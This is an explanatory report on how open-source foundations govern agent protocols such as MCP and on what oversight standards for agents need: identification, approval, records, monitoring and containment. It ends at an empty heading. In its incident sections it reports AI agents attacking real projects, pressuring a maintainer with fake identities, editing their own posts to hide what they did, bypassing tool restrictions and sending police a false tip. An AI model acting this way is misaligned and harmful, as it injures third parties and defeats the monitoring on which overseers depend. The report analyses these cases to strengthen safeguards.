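# How open-source foundations shape safety standards for AI agents

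## Foundations, de facto standards and agent oversight: the basics

An open-source foundation is a nonprofit organisation that holds the name, legal rights and budget of software projects whose code anyone may use. Technology companies supply much of the money through membership dues. Since late 2025, such foundations have owned much of the software that connects AI agents to other programs. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as sending messages or changing files, to reach a goal someone has set. Agents connect to their tools through a protocol. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) defines a protocol as a standardised set of rules for the format and exchange of data between systems. The specification is the document that sets out those rules.

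The most widely used agent protocol is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024 and donated to a foundation in December 2025. No law requires anyone to use it, but it has spread as a de facto standard, a specification that most of a field follows because others do. Developers can deviate from the specification, but each new adopter makes the protocol more useful to the rest, so whoever controls the specification has what Bucknall and colleagues call "significant power over the ecosystem without any formalised authority". That power extends to the supervision of agents: whether an agent must show who it acts for, whether it must ask before acting, and what record it leaves.

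### What a foundation does

Rival companies that want to maintain a technology together can sign a contract with one another, as they did in the early days of USB. The lawyer Biddle, in *Linux Foundation is Eating the World*, gives three reasons why such contracts fell out of favour in the United States. Each company could be held liable for another's misdeeds. The group was not a legal entity, so it could not open a bank account or own a trademark. And a direct agreement between competitors raised antitrust questions. A nonprofit corporation addresses the liability and ownership problems and gives the companies a more legally defensible place to meet. The companies are still subject to antitrust law, but US statutes favour joint standards work and, by Biddle's account, enforcers have rarely intervened.

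Owning a project's trademark gives a foundation some leverage. An open-source licence lets anyone copy and change the code, but the project's name stays with its owner. AllJoyn, a group that made software for connecting household devices, tied certain trademark and patent licences to the official version of its code to discourage companies from deviating from it.

Members pay dues, often in tiers, and the top tier often buys influence. When Biddle wrote, only members paying $50,000 could nominate and elect directors of the LoRa Alliance, which maintains a radio standard for low-power devices. Dues cover expenses such as staff, websites, legal work, product testing and conferences. The Linux Foundation, which began in 2000 around the Linux operating system, sells these services on a larger scale than anyone else. It hosted 10 projects in 2013 and 156 in early 2019.

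The Linux Foundation organises many of its projects under directed funds, which are budgets inside the foundation with their own members, charters and governing boards. *The Confidential Computing Consortium Fund Directed Fund Participation Agreement*, a contract for companies joining one such fund, states that the fund's purpose is to "raise, budget and spend funds" for a set of technical projects. The projects can be separate legal entities. For example, the fund in the GraphQL Foundation (2022) agreement supports one entity that writes the specification for GraphQL, a language for requesting data from web services, and another that writes code.

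In general, the governing board handles money, membership and the admission of new projects, while each project's maintainers, the people with authority to accept changes, make the technical decisions. A company that wants an approval rule in a protocol therefore has to persuade the maintainers, even if it has paid for a board seat. One person can serve in both groups, so how separate they are in practice depends on who their members are.

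For AI agents, the main directed fund is the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which the Linux Foundation (2025) announced on 9 December 2025. At the launch, Anthropic contributed MCP; Block, a payments company, contributed goose, a framework for running agents; and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a file format for instructing coding agents. Eight companies are "platinum" members, the top tier, and each has a seat on the board. In *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, Nalley (2026), who chairs the board and works for Amazon Web Services, put the total membership at 146 in February 2026. The AAIF has since added other projects, including Agent2Agent, a protocol from Google for communication between agents.

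### Three sources of standards

Biddle (2017), in *No Standard for Standards*, sorted the makers of computing standards into three groups:

- Formal standards bodies, which have some direct or indirect authority from governments. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) are the best known.
- Industry consortia, in which companies cooperate without any such authority. The Bluetooth and Wi-Fi groups belong here. Bucknall and colleagues add the AAIF, and also the Internet Engineering Task Force, which looks after most of the internet's protocols.
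- Single companies that publish a specification and promote it to everyone else, as Anthropic did with MCP for its first year.

Some large consortia are hard to tell from formal bodies, but the groups still give a rough idea of who writes the rules. In a 2010 count of 251 standards in one laptop, Biddle and coauthors traced 44% to consortia, 36% to formal bodies and 20% to single companies. The count is old and gives an obscure connector the same weight as a major network standard, but it shows that a technology can depend heavily on standards that no formal body wrote.

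Official backing does not guarantee use either. In the 1980s ISO and a forerunner of the ITU's standards arm developed a family of network protocols called OSI, with support from the European Community and large vendors such as IBM. Universities and researchers were already using TCP/IP, the protocols the internet still runs on. Bucknall and colleagues recount that by the early 1990s many of the ISO committees working on OSI were coordinating by email sent over TCP/IP.

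A standard can also involve more than one group. The formal body IEEE wrote the technical standard behind Wi-Fi. A consortium, the Wi-Fi Alliance, then named it, tested whether products worked together, and licensed a logo to those that did. Biddle thinks the importance of that testing and marketing "cannot be overstated", and safeguards that exist only on paper may need similar work.

### The specification and the code

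A specification is a text that describes what a program or device should do, and an implementation is a program or device that does it. One specification can have any number of implementations. Engineers read the Bluetooth specification, for example, and build their own products from it. Open-source projects often share a working program instead. This is quicker, but the licence lets anyone alter the program, and an altered version can lose its ability to connect with the others. Some groups therefore publish both a program and a text that specifies which version of the code is official.

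The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification marks required rules with MUST, recommended ones with SHOULD and optional ones with MAY. The MCP project also lists sample servers and software development kits, which are libraries of code that implement the protocol in various programming languages.

Developers who build on a kit inherit its behaviour, whether or not they read the specification. In April 2026, for example, the firm OX Security disclosed that the official kits passed a launch command from an application's settings to the operating system without checking it. Bucknall and colleagues report that all servers built on those kits inherited the problem. Anthropic replied that the design relies on settings being trustworthy and that application developers are responsible for safeguards. Adding a rule to the specification would not by itself have changed the code developers were already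 running.

### One tool call, from request to result

An MCP tool call involves three programs. The agent application, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code, is the one the user sees. It runs the model and connects it to tools. MCP documents call this application the "host", a term unrelated to a foundation hosting a project. The model is the AI system that generates text and requests tool calls. The MCP server offers tools, either on the user's own computer or over the internet. The application creates a small connector, called a client, for each server.

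The example in the Model Context Protocol (2026) documentation is a call to a weather service for San Francisco. That call carries little risk, but one that deletes a file or changes a database follows the same steps.

1. The application, through its client, sends the server a request for its list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for the inputs. The application combines the lists from all its servers and gives them to the model. An administrator can already intervene here by not connecting a server or by withholding a tool. The server can also restrict its list to the tools that the caller has permission to use.

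2. The user asks about the weather. The model produces a tool call with a name, "weather_current", and two inputs, the city and the units. Nothing has happened in the outside world yet, because the application intercepts the call before it goes anywhere.

3. The application can now show the call to a person and wait. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the page of the specification on tool calls, there SHOULD always be a human able to deny the call, and the application SHOULD ask for confirmation of sensitive operations. The wording is stronger in the Model Context Protocol overview, where applications "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". But that "must" is in lower case, and under the specification's own convention the key words have their defined force only in capitals.

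4. The client sends the call to the server. The message contains the tool's name, the inputs, the protocol version and a list of what the client can handle, and normally the application's name too. In the July 2026 release post from Model Context Protocol (2026), the example of a call over the web also has the tool's name in a header outside the body of the message. A company can use this to block or record calls at a gateway between the application and the server. None of the fields that the protocol requires shows whether a person approved the call, so an approved call and an unapproved one can look identical to the server.

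5. The server runs the tool. It MUST first validate the inputs, and it MUST have access controls and limit how often callers use its tools. It MAY also return a request for more input, such as a missing detail or a confirmation, and the client then sends the call again with the answer. This lets the author of a server build in a check of their own. The answer still comes by way of the application, so the server depends on the application having put the question to a person.

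6. The server returns a result, here the current weather, or an error. The application SHOULD validate the result before giving it to the model, and SHOULD log the use of the tool for later audit. The model then either answers the user or produces another call, and the cycle repeats from the second step. An application can stop the agent between any two calls.

Most of these points where a person or a rule can intervene are inside the agent application. In Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the application is designed to enforce consent requirements and handle the user's authorisation decisions, while servers are not supposed to read the whole conversation. According to the Model Context Protocol overview, MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". The maintainers can therefore write an approval rule, but the companies that make applications have to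 build it, and a server cannot directly check whether they have. The server's own access controls, and any gateway between it and the application, work even when the application fails to enforce the rule.

### Security, safety and oversight

Security means keeping attackers out. Safety means avoiding harm that an agent causes without an attacker's involvement. Oversight is people's ability to see what the agent does and correct it.

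An email tool can fail in security, safety or oversight. An example of a security failure is the unofficial MCP server for Postmark, an email service, that Bucknall and colleagues describe. It worked properly for 15 versions, then began secretly copying users' emails to an outside address. If the server works properly but the agent misreads an instruction and sends a confidential draft to every customer, the harm is a safety failure, because every password and permission worked as intended. Oversight concerns whether someone could have read the message before it was sent, found a record of it afterwards, or stopped the agent before it sent another.

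One measure can serve more than one of these aims. The Model Context Protocol page on tools recommends showing a call's inputs to the user to avoid "malicious or accidental data exfiltration", which covers both attacks and agent mistakes. The aims can also conflict. Hiding the conversation from servers protects privacy and limits what a hostile server can learn, but it also leaves an honest server with little basis for judging whether a call fits the user's request.

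Foundation documents often don't separate security, safety and oversight. Under the heading "Security and Trust & Safety", the MCP overview lists user consent (a matter of oversight) alongside data privacy and "tool safety", an entry that opens with a warning about arbitrary code execution, a classic security problem. It calls all of these "security principles". Of the seven working groups that Nalley lists at the AAIF, one is for "security and privacy" and none has safety or oversight in its name. But the names are weak evidence, since some work on oversight may be going on under other labels. The group on "identity and trust" has the task of allowing agents autonomy "while maintaining a human in the loop", and the one on "observability and traceability" probably covers record-keeping.

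Some uses of the word "safe" are less precise. Announcing its part in the AAIF, OpenAI (2025) wrote that open standards "make agents safer, easier to build, and more portable". It explained how common formats make agents more portable, but gave no comparable explanation of how they prevent harm. A common format makes it easier to attach one monitoring system to many agents, but it also makes it just as easy to give an agent many more tools. Whether anyone monitors how the agent uses those tools depends on rules that the format may or may not include.

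## Stating what an oversight standard must do

Anyone who wants a protocol to support supervision should work out what its rules must achieve before looking for a foundation to host them. Otherwise engineers may settle the question by accident when they choose defaults. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, give an example from web browsers. In 2019 Google announced a redesign of the interface that Chrome offers to extensions. The redesign restricted what any extension could do to web traffic, which made ad blockers less capable even though Google banned none of them. The designers of an agent protocol can likewise decide, without an explicit ban, how much a user can see or refuse.

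Much of the thinking about what oversight standards should cover comes from Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. They discuss the systems and shared protocols outside an agent that shape how it interacts with the world. They compare training a model to training drivers, and infrastructure to traffic lights and speed cameras. Some of the nine kinds of infrastructure they propose, such as ways for agents to make binding commitments to each other, are more about cooperation than supervision.

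### Eight oversight functions

An oversight function is one of the things people need in order to supervise an agent. Chan and colleagues' proposals, together with the incidents of 2026, suggest eight:

- Identifying the agent and its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. Each running copy of an agent needs its own identifier, protected by cryptography so that nobody can forge it. Someone also has to check who the principal is and link that identity to the agent. The link can stay private, for example with a trusted intermediary who reveals the name only when there is good reason. Login tokens already do part of this job, but each works with a single service, and none connects an agent to the sub-agents it creates.
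- Limiting permissions. The program that holds the data has to check each request against a list of what this particular agent may do. An agent that borrows its user's full login has no limits of its own.
- Human approval before consequential actions. This takes what Chan and colleagues call an oversight layer: a monitor that detects when someone should intervene, and an interface through which that person can reject the action or add information. The action has to wait for the answer, and "consequential" needs a definition that software can apply.
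- Tamper-resistant records. A useful log contains the action, its inputs, the time, the principal and any approval. A separate system has to write and store it, out of the agent's reach.
- Live monitoring. A person or program has to follow the agent's actions as they happen, with the power to block one. A log that nobody reads until later can explain the damage but can't prevent it.
- Stopping and undoing. A stop control has to sit outside the agent, cancel its credentials and reach any sub-agents. Undoing requires a saved earlier state or a service that can reverse the transaction. That may work for a mistaken change to a payroll, but nobody can unsend an email, so irreversible actions depend more on approval beforehand.
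- Containment. The operator runs the agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and restricts which outside addresses it can reach. This also covers actions that nobody thought to put on a list of permissions. An online service can contain agents from its own side by giving them a separate entrance, which it can shut in an emergency while human customers carry on.
- Reporting incidents to outsiders. People harmed by an agent need somewhere to report it and an identifier to quote. Operators who discover the harm first need a way to find those people and tell them.

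Some of these need a common standard more than others. Chan and colleagues note that identifiers are useful only if other parties recognise them, while a company can benefit from approval steps or an undo function even if few others have them. The case for a shared specification is therefore strongest for identification, and probably for reporting too.

An agent may be traceable without a universal register. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes placing distinctive text, called a canary, where the agent will read it. The method needs the cooperation of the company that runs the model, which can search its own records for the canary and find the account responsible. Simple canaries worked almost perfectly in tests where nobody was trying to evade them, and versions that survive paraphrasing still worked when someone tried to remove them.

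### What developers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documents 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025, 20 of which supported MCP. The Index is based on public documents and correspondence with developers, not on product tests, so a gap in it can mean either that a safeguard is missing or that the developer hasn't described it.

| Function | What Staufer and colleagues found among the 30 agents |
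|---|---|
| Identification | 7 publish stable identifiers and network addresses that websites can check; 6 use identifiers resembling those of an ordinary Chrome browser |
| Permissions | 8 consumer products limit what their tools can do |
| Approval | 3 command-line agents ask before sensitive operations such as editing files; 4 browser agents ask only at high-risk steps such as payments |
| Records | 10 show the user detailed traces of actions; 6 show summarised reasoning without them |
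| Monitoring | 5 offer a "watch mode" for critical actions; 12 have no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user hits a limit |
| Stopping | 20 document a way to pause or stop; 4 run autonomously with no documented way |
| Containment | 9 document a sandbox or virtual machine |
| Reporting | 18 have a bug bounty or a channel for disclosing vulnerabilities |

Even the better figures somewhat overstate what the products offer. Some business platforms let a customer stop all agents at once but not one individually. A trace on the user's screen may not be a record that an investigator could trust later. Bug bounties are meant for people who find security flaws, so someone who receives a false message from an agent may have nowhere to report it.

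The Index has eight fields on safety and evaluation for each agent, 240 in all, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of them. Only three agents had documented third-party testing. Buyers mostly can't use public documents to compare how products handle approval or containment.

### Two incidents from 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models could carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026 it gave seven models a security challenge on a simulated network, with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused,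 and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The agents were not contained because AISI had chosen to leave internet access open so that they could download tools. AISI says it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. The sandbox did protect AISI's own systems, though no agent tried to attack them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

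Live monitoring did not catch the agents' unsanctioned actions until 28 July, three days after they began. The alert came from general security software that detected odd network traffic, and AISI had no monitor built to watch the evaluation itself. Once staff knew, they stopped every run within an hour. Until then, the main obstacle to the agents was the software project's own code review, a human approval step that AISI did not control. When someone publicly challenged one agent's code, the agent altered its earlier posts to look harmless, which shows why an agent shouldn't be able to edit the record.

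The other case involves Claude. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes Claude running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, and getting around restrictions on data and on its own web-browsing tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies, which Anthropic notified. The company rates the real-world impact as minimal. In one test, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Loupia's *Anthropic coupe l'accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests* (2026) reports that the tip came to light two months later.

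An approval step before any form was sent to a real website would probably have caught the tip. Some of the other cases had permissions, but they were too easy to get around. Monitoring was two months late, so Anthropic could not have told the police any sooner. Containment came last. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

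An earlier Anthropic investigation shows that stored records can reveal incidents without live monitoring, though sometimes months late. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. One dated from January 2026, but staff found it only in August because their first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a batch. They then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, Claude reviewed those, and no further case of similar severity turned up. Without stored transcripts, staff might never have found the January case.

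AISI warns that it observed a few events under very specific conditions, so nobody can infer from them how often an ordinary product would behave this way. The events are better evidence about the safeguards, because two organisations with unusual expertise in AI safety lacked monitoring that would have caught the conduct as it happened.

### Four tests for a rule

A specification can mention all eight functions and still protect nobody. Four questions help to tell whether a given rule is worth much.

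1. Is the rule binding? A SHOULD or a MAY leaves the choice to the developer, and even a MUST needs some consequence for ignoring it, such as losing a certification.
2. Who carries the duty? The rule should name a party that is able to perform it, whether that is the maker of the agent application, the operator of a server or the business that deploys the agent.
3. Can an outsider verify it? A certificate is not enough by itself. Chan and colleagues recall TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that certified sites were less trustworthy than sites without the certificate.
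4. Does it still hold when the agent itself misbehaves? A safeguard that relies on the agent's honesty or good judgement fails exactly when people need it.

In MCP, the rule "ask the user before running a tool" is only a SHOULD. Making it a MUST would require deciding which tools it covers. If an agent has to ask before every tool call, even a weather lookup, people will soon approve requests without reading them. If it has to ask only about "sensitive" tools, each developer decides what counts as sensitive.

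The duty falls on the agent application, but the rule assumes that a user is present. Staufer and colleagues list six business products whose agents can start when an email arrives or a database changes, and then run with no human involved. HubSpot's Breeze, a tool for building business agents, requires approval by default, but its automatically triggered agents can run without approval. For agents like these, the rule would have to specify who gives approval and what happens if nobody responds.

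Verification is possible up to a point. A tester can install the application, tell the agent to delete a file and see whether a prompt appears. This test covers only one version with one set of settings, and it doesn't prove to a server that anyone approved a particular live call. Cryptographic signatures might provide that proof. ChatGPT Agent is the only one of the 30 products in the Index that signs its web requests, which lets a site confirm where they came from. If the approver's device signed each approval in a similar way, the server could check the approval's source too, though the signature would not prove that the person had read the request.

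Whether the rule still works when the model misbehaves depends on how the developer builds it. The model can't skip the step if the application's code blocks every call until someone answers, but if the model decides which calls are sensitive enough to ask about, the safeguard is only as reliable as the model's judgement. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated rerun of the AISI scenario. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it had said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. It also frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation.

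An approval prompt that contains the model's own explanation could pass on a bad justification, so the application should also show the approver the exact inputs. An agent might also pressure the approver, as Mythos 5 did with the maintainer, or find a way round the prompt. Anthropic describes Claude using link-shortening services to get past limits on its web-fetching tool. Requiring approval for one tool achieves little if the agent can do the same thing with another tool that doesn't require it.

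### What a protocol can do about an unreliable model

One could object that all this treats the symptoms. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the summer's security-testing incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A message format does not fix either of these problems in the models. Developers also cannot assume that the next model will be better. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, and AISI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

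The objection is right that the model is unreliable, but a protocol can still limit what the model can do. A server that checks permissions will refuse a forbidden request whatever reasoning produced it. A clear identifier helps the victim of a mistake find out who is responsible. Chan and colleagues also suggest that services and other agents could decline to deal with an agent that lacks certain safeguards, much as browsers warn people about sites without encryption. That would give developers a commercial reason to add the safeguards.

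Such features are easier to add early. Bucknall and colleagues note that the original internet protocols had no way to verify the stated source of a message, so an attacker could impersonate a trusted machine. Fixing these gaps later is slow, partly because each organisation gains little from a secure protocol until others adopt it. Adding an identity field to an agent protocol could be similarly slow if the maintainers wait until millions of servers work without one.

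A more serious limit is that a protocol governs only the actions that pass through it. An agent with a command line and an open internet connection can contact a website directly, bypassing any approval rule in MCP. Whoever runs the agent has to prevent this by restricting its network access. AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, and its testers must justify connecting an agent to the internet.

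## How a hosted project becomes the standard

A safeguard in a specification does little until the protocol spreads. Software that becomes a de facto standard under a foundation typically goes through five steps:

1. A company releases a specification along with code that already works, so developers can try it at once.
2. Rival companies support it too, because it solves a problem they share.
3. The company donates the project to a foundation, and no competitor owns the name any longer.
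4. The project's official software kits become the normal way to build on it.
5. Buyers start to expect it, and a product that lacks it becomes harder to sell.

The steps by which a project becomes the standard don't always happen in the same order. MCP had official software development kits when it launched. Google gave Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many computers, to a foundation about two years before some of its main rivals adopted it.

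### The arithmetic of a shared format

Suppose 10 agent applications each need to work with 1,000 tools. If every application has its own format, each pairing needs a separate connector, for a total of 10 × 1,000 = 10,000. With one shared format, each application and each tool needs only one connector, for a total of 10 + 1,000 = 1,010. In *Fireside Chat*, Soria Parra, who co-created MCP at Anthropic, gives the total for N applications and M tools with a shared format as N + M + 1, counting the protocol itself as the extra one.

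Applications that adopt the shared format late save the most work. An eleventh application would need 1,000 new connectors without the format and one with it. The existing connectors also make it hard for another format to compete, because it starts with no tools. Either the toolmakers have to write a second connector, or the new format's developers have to write it for them.

The example overstates the number of connectors saved, since nobody would have wanted every application to work with every tool. But it also leaves out the work of repairing custom connectors, which often broke with the next model update, according to GitHub's *MCP joins the Linux Foundation*.

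Adoption spreads a protocol's message format much more reliably than its safeguards, unless the official kits or the servers build those safeguards in. If 1,000 tools use the protocol, an application that gets the message format wrong can't connect to any of them, but one that skips the confirmation step before a sensitive call can still connect to all of them, because the servers can't detect the omission.

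### MCP's first two years

*Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) traces the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to the summer of 2024, when Soria Parra pitched the idea to a colleague, Justin Spahr-Summers. On 25 November, Anthropic published the specification together with software development kits, support in Claude Desktop, and ready-made servers for services such as Google Drive, Slack and GitHub. Block and Apollo had already built MCP into their systems, and four makers of coding tools were working on it.

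AI companies had tried to connect models to tools before MCP. Nick Cooper, an OpenAI engineer on MCP's steering committee, told GitHub that all the platforms had their own approaches, such as plugins and extensions, but "they just didn't get much traction".

Outside developers started writing MCP servers within days of the protocol's release. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) identifies an unofficial Google Calendar server published on 5 December 2024. Anthropic didn't add a ready-made calendar tool to its own chatbot until April 2025, and OpenAI followed in August.

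On 26 March 2025 OpenAI announced that it would support MCP, first in its kit for building agents and then in the ChatGPT desktop application. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic’s MCP LLM connectivity protocol* (2025) called this notable partly because Anthropic was OpenAI's best-funded startup rival. At about the same time, Microsoft released an MCP tool for operating web browsers.

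A new version of the specification, dated the same day as OpenAI's announcement, added support for servers that run over the internet and a way for users to authorise access to them. Until then most servers had run on the user's computer, which GitHub says limited their use in large companies. In July the Model Context Protocol project set up a formal process for proposing changes, with lead maintainers making the final decisions.

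Anthropic donated the Model Context Protocol (MCP) on 9 December 2025. Its *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* lists ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Visual Studio Code among the products that had already adopted MCP. It also reports more than 10,000 active public servers and over 97 million monthly downloads of the development kits for two programming languages.

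There is less evidence that buyers now expect MCP, and most of it comes from single companies. Engineers at Uber built a gateway that automatically turns the company's more than 10,000 internal services into MCP tools. The Agentic AI Foundation quotes one of them, Meghana Somasundara, as saying that MCP tools "are what make AI usable at Uber". Some software makers now include an MCP server in their products. The video editor DaVinci Resolve Studio and the 3D program Cinema 4D both added one in September 2026.

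### How many servers, and how much use

The often-quoted figure of over 70,000 MCP servers is the number of candidates Stein had found by February 2026, before checking them. Stein searched GitHub for projects that mention "mcp server" in their name, description, tags or introductory file, then added entries from the Smithery registry and two popular lists. This produced 73,338 candidates.

Stein then removed duplicates and any project that no GitHub user had starred (roughly, bookmarked). He used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to check whether each remaining entry was a valid server or just documentation or unrelated code. Stein also dropped servers whose descriptions did not clearly define any tools. That left 19,388 servers, about a quarter of the original number, with 177,436 tools. The smaller server count is the better estimate of working public servers, though it probably misses some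 badly documented ones. Neither count includes private servers inside companies.

Use is much more concentrated than supply. Stein could match 3,854 of the servers to download records. Servers that the lists mark as official, from companies such as PayPal and Stripe, offer fewer than 5% of the tools but account for 45 million of 78 million downloads. AgentMarketIndex's later count, *MCP servers ranked by measured installs*, shows a similar pattern. On 5 December 2026 it had 78,140 listings, nearly all from MCP's official registry, and ten of them accounted for about 65% of measured installs over 30 days. More than two thirds of the listings had no readable install count. If downloads roughly follow use, a safeguard in a few dozen popular servers would cover a large share of what agents do through MCP.

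People are also downloading riskier tools. Stein sorted the tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that act, for example by sending an email. Tools that act rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most of these supported medium-stakes work such as editing files, but tools for financial transactions were growing fast.

Downloads are far higher than at the time of the donation. Soria Parra and Delimarsky put downloads of the official kits at more than 700 million in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from more than 90 million a month a year earlier. Downloads since launch have passed 5 billion, including over 4.5 billion in the past year. These figures don't count users, because an automated system may fetch the same kit every time it builds or tests a program. Stein similarly warns that server downloads record installations and may mostly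 show what developers are trying out.

Tool calls measure use more directly, but public figures on them are incomplete. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that calls from ChatGPT users in August 2026 were 98 times their January level. It doesn't give the January number, which may have been low.

PostHog, which sells software for analysing how people use products, publishes live figures for its own MCP server. In one week recorded by its *MCP leaderboard*, Anthropic's models made about 65% of the calls and OpenAI's made 32%. One server is weak evidence about others, but a rival of Anthropic accounts for a substantial share of the traffic on this one.

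### What the donation changed

OpenAI adopted MCP more than eight months before the donation, and Google and Microsoft had also adopted it by then, so the foundation can't have caused their adoption. The donation also didn't change who makes the technical decisions. Anthropic announced that MCP's governance model would "remain unchanged", and Bucknall and colleagues confirm that the lead maintainers kept the final say.

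MCP's ownership did change. VentureBeat points out that until then, however widely MCP had spread, Anthropic owned it and could steer it or stop investing in it. Soria Parra says Anthropic had decided early on to create or find a foundation, because a true standard has to be neutral between vendors and free of trademark and licence risks.

One view is that a foundation merely ratifies a winner. The MCP project's announcement comes close to saying this when it describes the move as one that "formalizes" a commitment to openness the project had held from the beginning (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The view also fits Soria Parra's explanation that rivals joined because every AI company had the same connector problem, which made adopting MCP "simply rational". Soria Parra gives some credit to open governance, but the formal rules dated from July 2025, four months after OpenAI announced it would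 adopt MCP. Open code and public discussion may have been enough for that first step.

The other view is that a foundation makes it safe for competitors to invest further. Trying a format takes little work, and OpenAI started with support in a single developer kit, which it could have dropped. Rebuilding thousands of internal services around the format is a much bigger commitment, and a company might reasonably hesitate if a competitor owned the format. When the AAIF launched, Swami Sivasubramanian of Amazon Web Services said that a neutral home meant developers could "invest confidently" in MCP. The Linux Foundation announcement listed 49 members, and membership had roughly tripled by February 2026.

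This evidence is weaker than it looks. Amazon was a founding sponsor. GitHub makes a similar case about reduced risk, but its owner, Microsoft, is also a sponsor. Joining a foundation also doesn't show that a company put more engineers or money into the protocol.

The growth in downloads doesn't show how much the donation mattered either. Downloads rose almost eightfold in the year after it, but they had already gone from nearly nothing to over 90 million a month in the year before. In 2026, models also became much better at working as agents, and OpenAI made it easier for ChatGPT users to find and connect tools. The July release of MCP made it easier for service providers to handle more traffic because it was "stateless", meaning that each request carries all the information needed to process it, so any available machine can answer. To isolate the effect of the donation, a researcher would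 need a similar protocol that stayed with its original company, or figures on what rivals spent on MCP before and after December 2025.

The donation probably did little to attract MCP's first big adopters, but it may have done more to keep them. Bucknall and colleagues note that a competing protocol would need corporate backers, and many of the likely ones already support MCP through the AAIF. This suggests that someone with a new safeguard can't rely on a foundation's name alone to make an unused specification popular.

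### TCP/IP against OSI

The contest between TCP/IP and OSI is the best-known case of a working protocol beating an officially approved one. In 1975 a group of network researchers, including Vint Cerf, submitted a design to the international committee for telephone and telegraph standards, which rejected it as too risky and untested. Cerf then went to work for ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, where he and Robert Kahn developed the internet protocols with a small group of contractors.

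Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) started in 1977 as an ISO committee. According to IEEE Spectrum's *OSI*, each proposal had to pass through four stages, from working draft to international standard, while delegates defended their employers' products. Computer engineers and telephone engineers wanted incompatible designs, so the committees included options for both, which made OSI larger and more complex. Delegates also argued over the difference between "you will comply" and "you should comply".

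Meanwhile the US government paid several universities and a private firm to write versions of TCP/IP for popular operating systems. According to a history on ETHW, an engineering history site, this support let TCP/IP "leapfrog market forces". ARPA also stopped supporting the old protocol on its network on 1 January 1983, which forced contractors to switch to TCP/IP to stay connected.

Governments then tried to impose OSI. According to Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015), almost every government actively opposed adoption of the internet, which they saw as a non-standard American technology. The US Commerce Department also ordered federal agencies to buy OSI products, and *GOSIP Overview* dates enforcement to 15 August 1990. But the order covered only purchases, and many network administrators kept running TCP/IP, according to a history quoted in Purvy's *GOSIP & compliance* (2022).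 The same could happen if a government required AI agents to have an approval feature but didn't require anyone to turn it on.

Historians and engineers disagree about what mattered most in TCP/IP's win over OSI. IEEE Spectrum puts much of the blame on OSI's openness, which let any interested party take part and therefore obstruct. It also mentions cost, since anyone could implement TCP/IP for free, while companies had to buy paper copies of the OSI standards from ISO. The internet engineer Chiappa (2013), in *OSI*, finds that account largely accurate but too focused on the standards process. Chiappa calls TCP/IP's head start in users "really a Big Deal", because a bigger network lets each user reach more people.

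All these explanations fit MCP, which had free specifications, working code and a head start. But IEEE Spectrum's point about openness is a problem for anyone who wants wider participation in agent standards, because a process that gives outsiders a real say may take longer, and a competitor can establish its own standard in the meantime.

### Kubernetes against its rivals

Google released Kubernetes as open-source software in June 2014. It manages containers, which are programs packaged with everything they need to run, and keeps them running across a large group of machines. Its main rivals were Swarm, from Docker, and Mesos, which the startup Mesosphere sold in a commercial version.

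Google announced in July 2015 that it would give Kubernetes to a new Linux Foundation fund, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF). In 2017 the main rivals to Kubernetes, Mesosphere and Docker, announced support for it alongside their own systems. Amazon, Google's largest competitor in cloud computing, joined the CNCF that August and announced a Kubernetes service in November.

Kubernetes is better evidence than MCP for the view that donation makes investment safe, because Google donated Kubernetes before Amazon built a major service on it. Amazon might well have hesitated to do so while Google controlled the software. But IBM, Microsoft and Red Hat had all joined the project in 2014, a year before the donation was announced. Docker and Mesosphere were founding members of the CNCF, yet they promoted their own systems for two more years. By the time they supported Kubernetes, it had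 far more users and contributors than in 2015, so neutral ownership was at most one of several reasons for the change.

### Where the parallels fail

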